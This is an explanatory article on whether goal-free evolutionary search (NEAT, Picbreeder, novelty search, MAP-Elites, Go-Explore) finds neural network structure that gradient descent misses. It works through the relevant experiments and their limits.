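# Can evolution without a fixed goal find neural network structure that gradient descent misses?

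## What is the claim, and what are evolved networks and open-ended search?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues found that two neural networks can draw the same picture of a skull but build it in entirely different ways internally. Visitors to a website bred one network by choosing pictures they liked, and for most of the process they had no skull in mind. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produced the other network, with the finished skull as its target.

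The comparison revived an argument that the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others have made since around 2010. They hold that simulated evolution without a fixed goal can find solutions that a direct search misses, and that the networks it finds can have a tidier internal organisation than those that training produces.

### Two ways to change a network

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called its activation function. The result goes to other neurons, and the last ones produce the network's output. Once the wiring is fixed, the weights alone determine what the network does.

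Gradient descent looks for good weights by way of an objective, a measure fixed in advance that the search tries to improve. Usually this is a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the right ones. For a network that draws, the loss might be the squared difference between each pixel's colour and the same pixel in a target picture, summed over all pixels. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and one step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

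new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A single neuron, for example, might multiply its input by one weight. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.1, the output is 0.2. If the correct output is 0.8, the squared error is 0.36, and its slope with respect to the weight is −2.4. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.22 and the output to 0.44, and the error falls to about 0.13. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together in this way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is used to train today's large language models, estimates the slope from samples of the data instead of computing it from all of the data.

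An evolutionary step uses no slope. The program copies a network several times, changes the copies at random, and keeps some of them as parents of the next round. In the example, the copies might have weights of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.31, and a program that selects for outputs close to 0.8 would keep the last, whose output is 0.62. Neuroevolution is the production of networks by mutation, recombination and selection. It wastes most of its trials because the random changes aren't directed toward lower error. But selection can use any way of choosing one copy over another, including a person's taste, for which no one can compute a slope.

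Open-ended evolution differs from gradient descent in two ways that are easy to confuse: it makes changes at random instead of calculating them, and it has no fixed objective. Evolution can also be used with a fixed objective, such as maximizing a target score. Much of the dispute is about which of these differences would explain any structure that gradient descent misses.

### The hope of endless invention

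The idea of a search without a goal comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the processes of living things in computers. In the Jim Rutt Show interview *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*, Stanley points out that natural evolution presumably began with a single cell and produced photosynthesis, bird flight and human intelligence, all in one run. Evolution never reached a final solution, and Stanley counts human technology as the other great example of such a process.

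Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, described creating an open-ended process on a computer as a grand challenge for computer science, alongside artificial intelligence. Stanley (2019), in *Why Open-Endedness Matters*, asked what it would mean to start such a process. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, still list building credibly open-ended artificial systems as an open problem.

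What exactly would count as success? In the usage of Kumar and colleagues, open-ended search is a divergent process that collects interesting discoveries along the way and has no final goal. That leaves "interesting" to the reader. Soros and Stanley tried in 2014 to be stricter and gave four conditions that an evolutionary process must meet to be open-ended:

- individuals have to pass some minimal criterion before they may reproduce;
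- the evolution of new individuals has to open up new ways of passing it;
- individuals have to decide for themselves how they interact with their world;
- the encoding must put no ceiling on how complex an individual can become.

A more general definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, dropped the requirement that the system be evolutionary and defined open-endedness by its effect on an observer. Picture a system that puts out one artifact after another, designs for aircraft for instance, and someone who tries to predict what is coming. The observer has seen everything up to time t, builds a statistical model from it and predicts the artifact at some later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the error and E for an average over chance. The system is novel if, whatever t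 and T are, there is a still later artifact T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that something harder to predict always lies ahead. It is learnable if a longer history always helps, which means that for every time t′ between t and T

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for that observer when both hold. A television showing static fails because an observer who has learned that the dots are uniformly random is no longer surprised. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels also fails, because it stays surprising but the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system qualifies can depend heavily on the observer. To a student of engineering, the aircraft designs are both new and learnable, but a mouse could never learn the principles behind them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics might find nothing new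 in them. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while, such as AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world and kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

Under this definition, an open-ended system can have a goal. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended within its narrow domain, even though it was trained to win. Stanley and his colleagues use "open-ended" more narrowly, for search with no final goal, and their argument about neural networks depends on this narrower sense.

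### NEAT: growing a network from almost nothing

The networks in the skull comparison derive from an algorithm published in 2002. In most neuroevolution before then, the experimenter chose the wiring and evolution adjusted only the weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, a method that evolves both, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*.

NEAT represents each network as two lists of genes. Each node gene represents one neuron and records whether it is an input, an output or a hidden neuron between them. Each connection gene records which neuron a link starts from, which one it leads to, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number that marks when the link first appeared. Every network in the first generation is as small as possible, with inputs wired directly to outputs and no hidden neurons.

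From there, mutation changes the network in three ways. Most often it adjusts the weights slightly. Less often it adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected neurons. More rarely still, it adds a neuron by splitting an existing connection. NEAT disables the old connection and puts the new neuron in its place, giving the connection into the neuron a weight of 1 and the connection out of it the old weight. The signal passes through almost as before, and later mutations can put the new neuron to use. In the smaller populations of the original experiments, the chance of adding a neuron was 3 per cent and the chance of adding a connection was 5 per cent.

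NEAT uses innovation numbers to match genes when two networks mate. Without them, if two parents hold the same three hidden neurons in opposite orders, A, B, C and C, B, A, swapping neurons by position can produce C, B, C, which lacks A. NEAT avoids this by numbering each new connection gene in a single count that runs through the whole experiment. For example, a network might have three inputs (neurons 1 to 3), an output (4), a hidden neuron (5) and six connection genes. If a mutation links neuron 3 to neuron 5, the new gene gets number 7. If another mutation then splits the link from 3 to 4 by inserting neuron 6, the new genes for the links from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 4 get numbers 8 and 9. Descendants inherit these numbers unchanged, so two genes with the same number must come from the same ancestral gene. When two networks mate, the program lines up their genes by number, chooses randomly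 between the parents' versions of each gene they share, and takes the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

One obstacle remains. A network that has just gained a neuron usually performs worse at first, and would die out before evolution could tune it. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species and makes networks compete mainly with their own kind. It measures the distance between two networks as

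δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here D is the number of unmatched genes within the other parent's range of gene numbers, E is the number of unmatched genes beyond that range, W is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger network. The three constants set how much each term matters. Networks closer than a threshold share a species, and each network's score is divided by the number of networks in its species, which keeps any single species from taking over.

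Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested NEAT on the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The smallest network that can solve it has one hidden neuron. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, taking 32 generations on average, and its solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden neurons. On a harder task, balancing two poles on a moving cart, it was 25 times faster than one competing method and five times faster than another. Both of those methods were also forms of neuroevolution, so these results are not evidence against gradient descent. NEAT also had a fixed objective in all these tests, and it was others who later used it for open-ended search.

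### Networks that draw

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a network that draws one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and the pixel's distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²). Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture, at any resolution. A CPPN of this kind is evolved without any training pictures, whereas a modern image generator learns from a huge collection of pictures and can then draw any number of new ones.

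The neurons of an ordinary network mostly share one activation function. A CPPN mixes several, such as sine, cosine, the bell-shaped Gaussian, the S-shaped sigmoid and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. This mixture makes symmetry and repetition easy to produce. The Gaussian in these networks, 2e^(−x²) − 1, gives about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a neuron that applies it to x produces a pattern with left-right symmetry. Any later neuron that takes input only from this one will be symmetric too. A neuron computing sin(10x) repeats its pattern about three times across a picture that runs from −1 to 1. Adding a little of x itself to either neuron's output gives symmetry with variation or repetition with variation, the latter as in the fingers of a hand.

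Stanley's design in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* is inspired by the chemical gradients that form along an embryo's main axes. A gradient that peaks in the middle prepares a two-sided body, and a repeating one prepares segments. He proposed that networks of functions feeding into one another could capture the same relations without simulating growth. NEAT needed only a slight change to evolve such networks, which was to also give each new neuron an activation function drawn at random from the set.

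CPPNs are unusually easy to inspect. A 128 by 128 pixel picture shows the network's output for all 16,384 inputs, one per pixel. Researchers can also make a picture of each hidden neuron by colouring every pixel according to how strongly the neuron responds there, and so follow the skull as it takes shape from neuron to neuron. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs to display.

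The encoding favours regular patterns, but this may not be enough to produce recognisable pictures without a person choosing among them. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) evolved CPPNs with random choices in place of human ones, for about as many generations as people typically used. The pictures had far more structure than random pixels, but none looked like anything recognisable. This was only an illustration with a handful of images, which no one scored.

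### A session on Picbreeder

People did this on a website called Picbreeder. Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show that he built it because nobody knew how to program an open-ended process, but people clearly take part in one. If visitors made the choices and a computer recorded them, the result would be an open-ended process with a complete history. He admits that this is a kind of cheating. It also means that the best-known evidence for evolution without a fixed goal comes from a system in which people, who already know what a face looks like, did the selecting.

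A visitor who started from scratch saw 15 pictures drawn by small random CPPNs, most of them blobs and gradients, and picked between one and 14 of them. The program crossed the chosen networks if there were several, mutated them, and displayed 15 offspring. It didn't score the pictures or compare them with a target. It also left out NEAT's division into species, since people with different tastes already keep a population varied. A visitor could go back a generation, ask for new offspring, adjust the size of the changes, or let only the colours vary.

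Anyone who liked a picture could publish it with its network, and others could continue breeding from it. Secretan and colleagues call this branching. They designed it because people who breed pictures alone tend to tire after 10 to 20 generations, which is rarely enough for anything remarkable to appear. With branching, a line of descent can run to hundreds of generations without tiring anyone. One user took 40 generations to get from a random start to a landscape with a shoreline and a skyline. A branch from an existing landscape reached a different one in 14, because it inherited the layout of the scene.

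By 2011 visitors had published more than 7,000 pictures from over 140,000 generations, roughly 20 generations per picture. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the total was almost 10,000 pictures by more than 1,000 users. The site ran from 2008 until about 2016, and the archive that Earle and colleagues used holds 9,758 published images, including butterflies, cars and skulls, along with their ancestry. The large majority of visitors showed little interest in breeding anything, and a dedicated core kept the site going.

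### Three claims

Stanley and his colleagues draw several conclusions from Picbreeder and related experiments. They are easy to blur, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. Search without a fixed goal reaches solutions that direct optimisation towards the goal does not.
2. Where both arrive at the same behaviour, search without a fixed goal leaves a better-organised network behind it.
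3. Large models, which come from gradient descent on a fixed objective, suffer from the lack of such organisation.

The claim about reaching solutions is the oldest. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley asked whether setting an objective might do hidden harm. They pointed to Picbreeder and to novelty search, a form of evolution that selects individuals for behaving differently from those seen before. The skull comparison cannot help settle this claim, because gradient descent was given the finished skull as its target and reproduced it almost perfectly.

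The skull does bear on representation, the way a network encodes what it has learned in its weights and inner activations. Kumar and colleagues named a bad kind and a good kind. In the bad kind, fractured entangled representation (FER), separate mechanisms handle a single concept, and unrelated concepts interfere with each other. A network that draws the left and right halves of a face by two unconnected routes is fractured. An image generator is entangled if the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues liken FER to software full of copied and pasted code, where fixing one copy leaves the others wrong.

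The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues treat it as an ideal that real networks may only approach. A UFR is more than a compact encoding. The shortest possible encoding of one picture of a skull might have no separate control for opening the jaw or closing an eye, because reproducing that picture requires neither, but those controls would be useful for drawing other skulls. Kumar and colleagues test for such controls with weight sweeps, in which they vary a single weight and observe how the picture changes.

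Nobody can quantify any of this yet. Stanley concedes on The Jim Rutt Show that he has no good general measure of FER, and he bases his case largely on how different the pictures of the neurons look. That is a reasonable place to start for a network that draws, but the lack of a measure becomes a serious gap when the claim is extended to systems whose neurons cannot be viewed as pictures.

Kumar and colleagues extend the claim to large models, challenging what they call representational optimism, the usually unspoken belief that a model's inner organisation improves along with its scores as it grows. If that belief is wrong, they expect problems with generalisation, creativity and further learning. Generalisation would suffer where training data are thin, since a principle the model has learned in fragments may not carry over to a new case. Creativity would suffer because varying something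 well requires keeping its regularities intact. Further learning would be less efficient because an improvement in one copy of a skill, such as arithmetic as used in calculus, would not reach the other copies. All this is conjecture from small networks. Stanley says those in the paper have dozens to hundreds of connections, compared with billions in a language model, and he leaves open how far large models have the problem.

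So someone can believe that the evolved skull network is better organised and still doubt that the way language models are trained makes them worse. They can also accept that goals mislead a search without believing that searching without a goal produces better-organised networks.

Kumar and colleagues make a narrower claim than readers sometimes take from the paper. They tested what they call conventional SGD, which trains a network of fixed shape towards one fixed objective, and they do not claim that all gradient descent must produce fractured representations. They allow that SGD in the service of novelty, for example, might do much better. They expect fracture from evolutionary algorithms too, especially those that pursue a single fixed objective. They use Picbreeder to show that a network with the same output can look very different inside, not to argue that it is a better way to train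 networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley from the earlier paper, have since reported in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) that an extra term in the loss can steer ordinary gradient descent towards more regular representations, without evolution.

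## Why might a search without a goal succeed where a search for the goal fails?

Suppose a robot starts at the west end of a maze and the exit lies due east. A corridor leads straight towards the exit but stops at a wall just short of it. The only way through is a long detour that goes north from the start and comes back down on the other side of the wall. A program that evolves the robot's controller might score each robot by how close to the exit it stops. Robots that drive into the dead end get nearly the best possible score, and robots that set off along the real route get a poor one. Before long, most of the population ends up at the wall, and any mutation that turns a robot back lowers its score.

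A search for the goal can fail because of deception, where improving the objective leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing the fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't reach that objective in a reasonable time.

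Researchers already had remedies for misleading objectives. Some kept the population varied, as NEAT does with its species, and others trained on a series of easier objectives before the real one. Lehman and Stanley reply that a varied population still follows the same misleading score. A series of easier objectives can work, but designing one requires knowing the stepping stones, the intermediate results that lead to the solution, and nobody knows these for an ambitious goal.

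### Scoring robots by how different they are

Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and rewards robots for ending up where others have not. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what an individual did. In the maze this is the robot's final position. The program runs each new robot, records its descriptor and compares it with the current population and with an archive, a permanent store of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The robot's score is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

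ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ is the closest other behaviour, μ₂ the next closest, and so on. A robot scores high if it stops where few others have stopped. If the score passes a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive. The highest scorers become parents, and the rest of the evolutionary algorithm runs as usual.

In the maze above, put the start at (0, 0) and the exit at (10, 0). Say that the archive holds four earlier robots, which stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0), (7, 0) and (8, 0), and that three new robots make up the current population. With k = 2 they score as follows:

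| Robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the end of the dead end | (9, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, on the way round | (4, 8) | 10 | 8.3 |
| C, partway down the corridor | (4, 0) | 6 | 3 |

Robot A's nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 metres away, so its novelty score is their average, 1.5. Robot B's are robot C, 8 metres away, and an archived robot about 8.5 metres away, so it scores about 8.25. Ranking the robots by novelty gives the order B, C, A, the reverse of their ranking by distance to the exit, where B does no better than a robot that never left the start. B's advantage doesn't last, because once B is in the archive, a later robot that stops in the same place has a neighbour at distance zero and scores only about half as much. To score well again, its descendants have to go somewhere else, and one of the few places left is further along the route.

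Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is more than a slow way of trying everything, because there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Many different networks drive a robot into the same corner, and novelty search stops rewarding them once a few have done so. NEAT also starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two simulated mazes, the second much more deceptive than the first. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the rough direction of the exit. NEAT evolved the controllers with identical settings except for the basis of selection, which was novelty, closeness to the exit, or random numbers. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trial drives per run.

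The next experiment used a harder problem, a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation. The robot's only sensors were contact sensors in its feet, one in each, and it had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. Selection rewarded the distance covered in 50 runs and novelty in another 50, with the robot's position at each second as the novelty descriptor.

| Task | Selection for | Result | Mean trials to solve | Mean connections |
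|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 18,274 | 24.6 |
| Medium maze | closeness to exit | 40 of 40 runs | 56,334 | 66.7 |
| Hard maze | novelty | 39 of 40 runs | 35,109 | 33.5 |
| Hard maze | closeness to exit | 3 of 40 runs | – | – |
| Walking | novelty | 4.04 m on average | – | 87.5 |
| Walking | distance covered | 2.88 m on average | – | 272.9 |

Random selection solved the hard maze in four runs, so selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better there than selecting at random. On the medium maze, random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, well behind novelty search, which is good evidence that novelty search does more than explore at random.

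The walking task is deceptive because an early robot can cover the most ground by falling forwards, and a better fall is not a step towards walking. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but it soon runs out of them. About 80 per cent of its runs found a repeating gait, while more than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance produced robots that took fewer than four steps. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from selecting for distance. Novelty search's results varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

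The experiment shows that changing what selection rewards can make the same evolutionary algorithm succeed or fail. It provides no direct evidence about gradient descent, because both searches used evolution.

Novelty search produced networks with roughly a third as many connections as the search for the goal did, and Woolley and Stanley cite that result as the inspiration for their study of how objectives affect representation. The result is weak evidence that goalless search produces better-organised networks, because a smaller network is not necessarily better organised. The search for the goal also took three times as long on the medium maze, and NEAT keeps adding connections as it runs, so that search had more time to accumulate them.

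The effect also appears in genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs instead of neural networks. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, found that novelty search beat ordinary selection on a deceptive maze and on the artificial ant, a standard test in which a program steers an ant towards food. Novelty search also evolved smaller programs in every variation they tried.

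Doucette and Heywood (2010), in *Novelty-based Fitness*, got a different result on the Santa Fe Trail, a well-known version of the ant problem that researchers chose for its deceptiveness. They tried three scores that used novelty, one of them mixed with the usual count of food eaten. The food count alone did better overall, so novelty doesn't reliably win even on a deceptive task. However, the programs that novelty found generally scored much better on new test trails than on the training trails.

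### Stepping stones in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues directly tested how much intermediate steps matter. They used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for the energy to run. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce.

Programs could earn extra energy by computing logic functions on 32-bit strings. Their only logic instruction was nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, so they had to build every other logic function from it. The most complex of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings match and 0 elsewhere, and takes at least five nands. The reward doubled with each nand a function required, so the two simplest functions multiplied a program's energy supply by 2 and EQU multiplied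 it by 32.

When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in every possible combination, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tried more programs on average, about 21 million against 12 million.

Fitness rarely rose steadily on the way to EQU. In one population that the team traced step by step, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that damaged program. When the researchers undid the mutation in the first program that could compute EQU, the program lost that ability. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, it depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

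This is strong evidence that rewarding only the final goal can fail completely. But the search succeeded when it had more goals. The experimenters chose eight simpler functions in advance, all made from the same parts as EQU, and rewarded the harder ones more. They expected to be accused of having "stacked the deck" and answered that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. That answer is fair in biology, where the question is whether natural selection can build complex features at all, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reach a goal without knowing the stepping stones. Also, none of the populations evolved under selection for novelty.

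Still, the designers didn't need to know the exact path. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from the immediate parent in at least one of the 23 successes. Having many intermediate rewards was enough, and novelty search is an attempt to provide such rewards without listing them beforehand.

### The case against ambitious objectives

Stanley and Lehman's central claim in their technical chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) is that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". They later presented the argument to general readers in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

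A stepping stone need not resemble what it leads to. Humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, and a breeder who selected flatworms for their resemblance to humans would have made little progress. An objective usually measures resemblance to the goal or distance from it, so it can't be used to identify such a stepping stone. The further away the goal is, the less the early steps are likely to resemble it, and the less the objective helps. Lehman and Stanley conclude that objectives work well for modest goals and fail for the most ambitious ones.

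Their favourite illustration is the Picbreeder skull. Woolley and Stanley traced its ancestry over 74 generations and found pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Someone breeding for a skull would have had little reason to keep them.

Natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology are wider examples of processes without a single final goal. Lehman and Stanley point out that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, which counts against the view that reproduction is evolution's goal. They think most of evolution's inventions came from finding new ways to live. They also propose a trade-off between pursuing a specific goal that isn't too ambitious and finding many interesting things that nobody specified in advance.

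The examples from history are less convincing than the experiments. The idea that selection doesn't explain the rise of complexity is controversial among biologists, as Lehman and Stanley acknowledge. Many people who develop technology pursue definite goals, even though they don't all share a single one. The examples are also all successes, and we can't tell whether goalless search is better at reaching great discoveries without also counting the goalless searches that failed.

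Lehman and Stanley tested one part of the argument, that objectives become less useful as problems get harder. They generated 360 random mazes, with shortest routes from about 10 to 100 steps, and evolved programs to steer through each one, running each kind of selection ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection for closeness to the exit, and its success fell off more slowly as the mazes got harder. But every method got worse, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80 steps. These results fit the claim that specific, ambitious goals are hard to reach by any method, but they also show that searching without a goal doesn't make them reachable.

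### Is there a goal hidden in the descriptor?

One objection is that the behaviour descriptor reintroduces a goal into novelty search. In the maze task, the robot must reach a certain place, and the descriptor records the place it reached. Novelty search would probably not have solved the maze if the descriptor had instead recorded how often the robot turned left.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the objective uses the same information, since it also depends only on the final position, and that the descriptor does not favour any location. The descriptor evidently doesn't need to be precise, since they also had success with much cruder ones. In one set of runs, they laid a grid over the hard maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with a grid of four by four squares, the worst they tried, the search found solutions after about 117,000 trials on average,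 roughly three times as many as before.

Novelty search needs a descriptor that distinguishes the behaviors that matter. When the descriptor was distance from the exit, so that a robot scored well for reaching an unusual distance, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of the exit can be equally far from it, and this descriptor treats them as the same. If one is in a dead end and the other is on the route to the exit, novelty search may discard the one on the route.

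So the objection is partly right. The experimenter has to know which differences between behaviours matter for the task, though not which behaviours are better. That is less than using an objective requires, but choosing well is not a solved problem. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) studied the choice of descriptor in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* because they thought the reasons for the method's success were still poorly understood.

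### Getting lost in a large space

Lehman and Stanley also tested whether novelty search would spend forever on pointless variety when there are many ways to behave. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each drive, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance.

Removing two outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space, left novelty search solving the maze in only five of 100 runs. Selection for closeness to the exit solved it in two, which is not significantly different. A robot could now be novel by stopping at a new spot outside, without learning anything about the maze.

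These results are compatible. A path recorded at 200 moments has 400 numbers, but each position is close to the one before and the walls limit all of them, so there are far fewer really different paths than 400 independent numbers would allow. Novelty search suffers when there are many easy ways to be different that don't help it reach a solution. *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (Cuccu and Gomez, 2011) used a task with a much larger space of solutions and found that novelty alone had no advantage over ordinary selection, though novelty could improve ordinary selection by keeping the population varied.

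Long descriptors can also make the score less meaningful. *BR-NS* (2021) explains that in many high-dimensional spaces, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally distant, so the distance to the nearest ones carries little information. Most novelty search experiments have used fewer than eight dimensions.

Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only in individuals that meet some minimal criterion, which would rule out the robots that leave the maze. They also concede that novelty search may not suit pattern classification, such as sorting pictures into categories, because it has nothing like the maze's walls to limit the search. Classification is one of the most common uses of gradient descent.

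### Who decides that the search has succeeded?

Novelty search cannot detect when a robot has reached the exit, so the experimenter checks every robot and stops the run when one gets there. The experiments therefore measure a search without a goal by how well it reaches one, so the goal still seems to have a role.

The check has no influence on which robots reproduce, so it cannot explain why the search gets to the exit. But once a robot reaches the exit, novelty search doesn't favour making it faster or more reliable, which matters if someone wants a good solution and not just any solution. Lehman and Stanley recommend using an ordinary objective to refine promising results. They report that the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret found something similar in the maze, where novelty alone reached solutions fastest and adding the objective made them more exact.

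Novelty could itself be called an objective, since the program tries to maximise a novelty score. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective, as researchers normally use the word, describes where the search should end up. The score favours no fixed region, and a behaviour that scores well at first scores badly once others resemble it. The search can leave a dead end because the behaviours it rewards keep changing, even though the formula stays the same.

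### Did the experimenters choose tasks that suit novelty?

Lehman and Stanley designed their first two mazes with dead ends near the exit, so closeness to the exit unsurprisingly misled the search. The results from the 360 random mazes are good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on convenient layouts, and the walking robot shows that it also occurs outside mazes.

Neither reply shows that a better objective would have failed. In a maze, the length of the remaining route would be a far better score than the straight-line distance and would not lead robots into dead ends, but computing it requires knowing the way through. An experimenter with a good measure of progress has little reason to ignore it, but novelty may be the better choice when the only available measure is a bad one. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search with an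 objective.

### Following novelty with a gradient

If novelty is useful, gradient methods might pursue it too. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a group that included Lehman, Stanley and Clune, tried something close to this. They used evolution strategies, which perturb all of a network's weights at random many times and move towards the perturbations that scored well. If θ stands for the weights, ε₁ to εₙ for the random perturbations, σ for their size, α for the step size and N for the novelty score, one step is

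θ_new = θ + α/(nσ) × [N(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + N(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

A perturbation that led to unusual behaviour counts for more in the sum, so the network's weights move in that direction. The sum estimates the slope of novelty with respect to the weights. The estimate comes from trial and error, but it serves the same purpose as a slope computed with calculus.

Conti and colleagues applied this to a simulated humanoid learning to walk, using its final position as the descriptor. On the ordinary task, searching for novelty alone, without using the reward, consistently produced walking, but following the reward did better. They also acknowledge that the descriptor was aligned with the task, since reaching new places encourages walking.

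They then put a three-sided enclosure in front of the humanoid and rewarded it only for distance travelled towards it. Every run that followed the reward alone got stuck inside. Novelty alone avoided the trap but made slow progress afterwards. The best method followed the reward until progress stalled, gave novelty more weight until the humanoid got out, and went back to the reward. On the ordinary task, the same method did about as well as the reward alone.

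The humanoid escaped because the search stopped following a misleading reward. The search followed an estimated gradient and did not use NEAT's mutation and recombination. If a gradient method fails on a deceptive task, the cause may therefore be its objective rather than its use of gradients.

Conti and colleagues also limit the problem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, so an agent that keeps walking into a trap learns only about the trap. In supervised learning, the network gets a fixed set of examples with the right answers, and they note that researchers do not think local optima are a problem there. The network that gradient descent trained to draw the Picbreeder skull had a target of this kind, so the sort of deception found in the maze cannot explain why it is organised differently inside.

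## Does the advantage hold on problems harder than mazes?

Novelty search can get a robot out of a maze, but it doesn't reward a fast robot more than a slow one. Later methods still collect varied stepping stones, but they also reward quality. One of them solved a task on which a standard reinforcement learning method never earned a reward, though all of these later methods use an objective somewhere.

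### The best of every kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best individual it has found for each kind of behaviour. The experimenter picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which solutions may differ, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, and each cell holds at most one individual. After placing some random individuals, the algorithm repeats three steps:

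1. pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the robot in it;
2. test the copy to find its speed, height and weight;
3. put the copy in the cell that fits its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose one cell holds a light robot that runs at 2 metres per second. A copy of similar build that runs at 2.5 takes its place. A much heavier copy that moves at only 0.3 also survives if the cell for its weight is empty. Selection for speed alone would discard the heavy robot.

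Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel retina contained a certain kind of pattern. The grid sorted the networks by the length of their connections and by modularity, which measures how cleanly a network divides into separate groups of neurons. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites did better than random sampling and better than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Its best network even scored higher than the best from that algorithm, which was designed only to find high-scoring networks. The results come from a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo the experiments.

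Lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the grid before reaching a good network. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. This suggests that the advantage comes from movement between cells, since an individual that is mediocre in one cell can have a descendant that excels in another.

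The grid contained modular networks, but the experimenters had made modularity one of its features, so the result doesn't show that a varied search produces well-organised networks on its own.

### Returning before exploring

Some Atari games are hard for reinforcement learning because they rarely give any points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2020) attributes failures on these games to two causes. An algorithm may lose track of promising places it has visited, or its random exploratory actions may prevent it from getting back to them.

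The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It shrinks each game frame to a coarse image, so that similar screens count as the same situation, and stores the best route to each one. It then picks a stored situation, restores the game to that point and plays random actions from there. It adds new situations to the archive and replaces stored routes when it finds better ones. A second phase uses the high-scoring routes as demonstrations to train a neural network, with random disturbances added so that the network can't simply memorise the moves.

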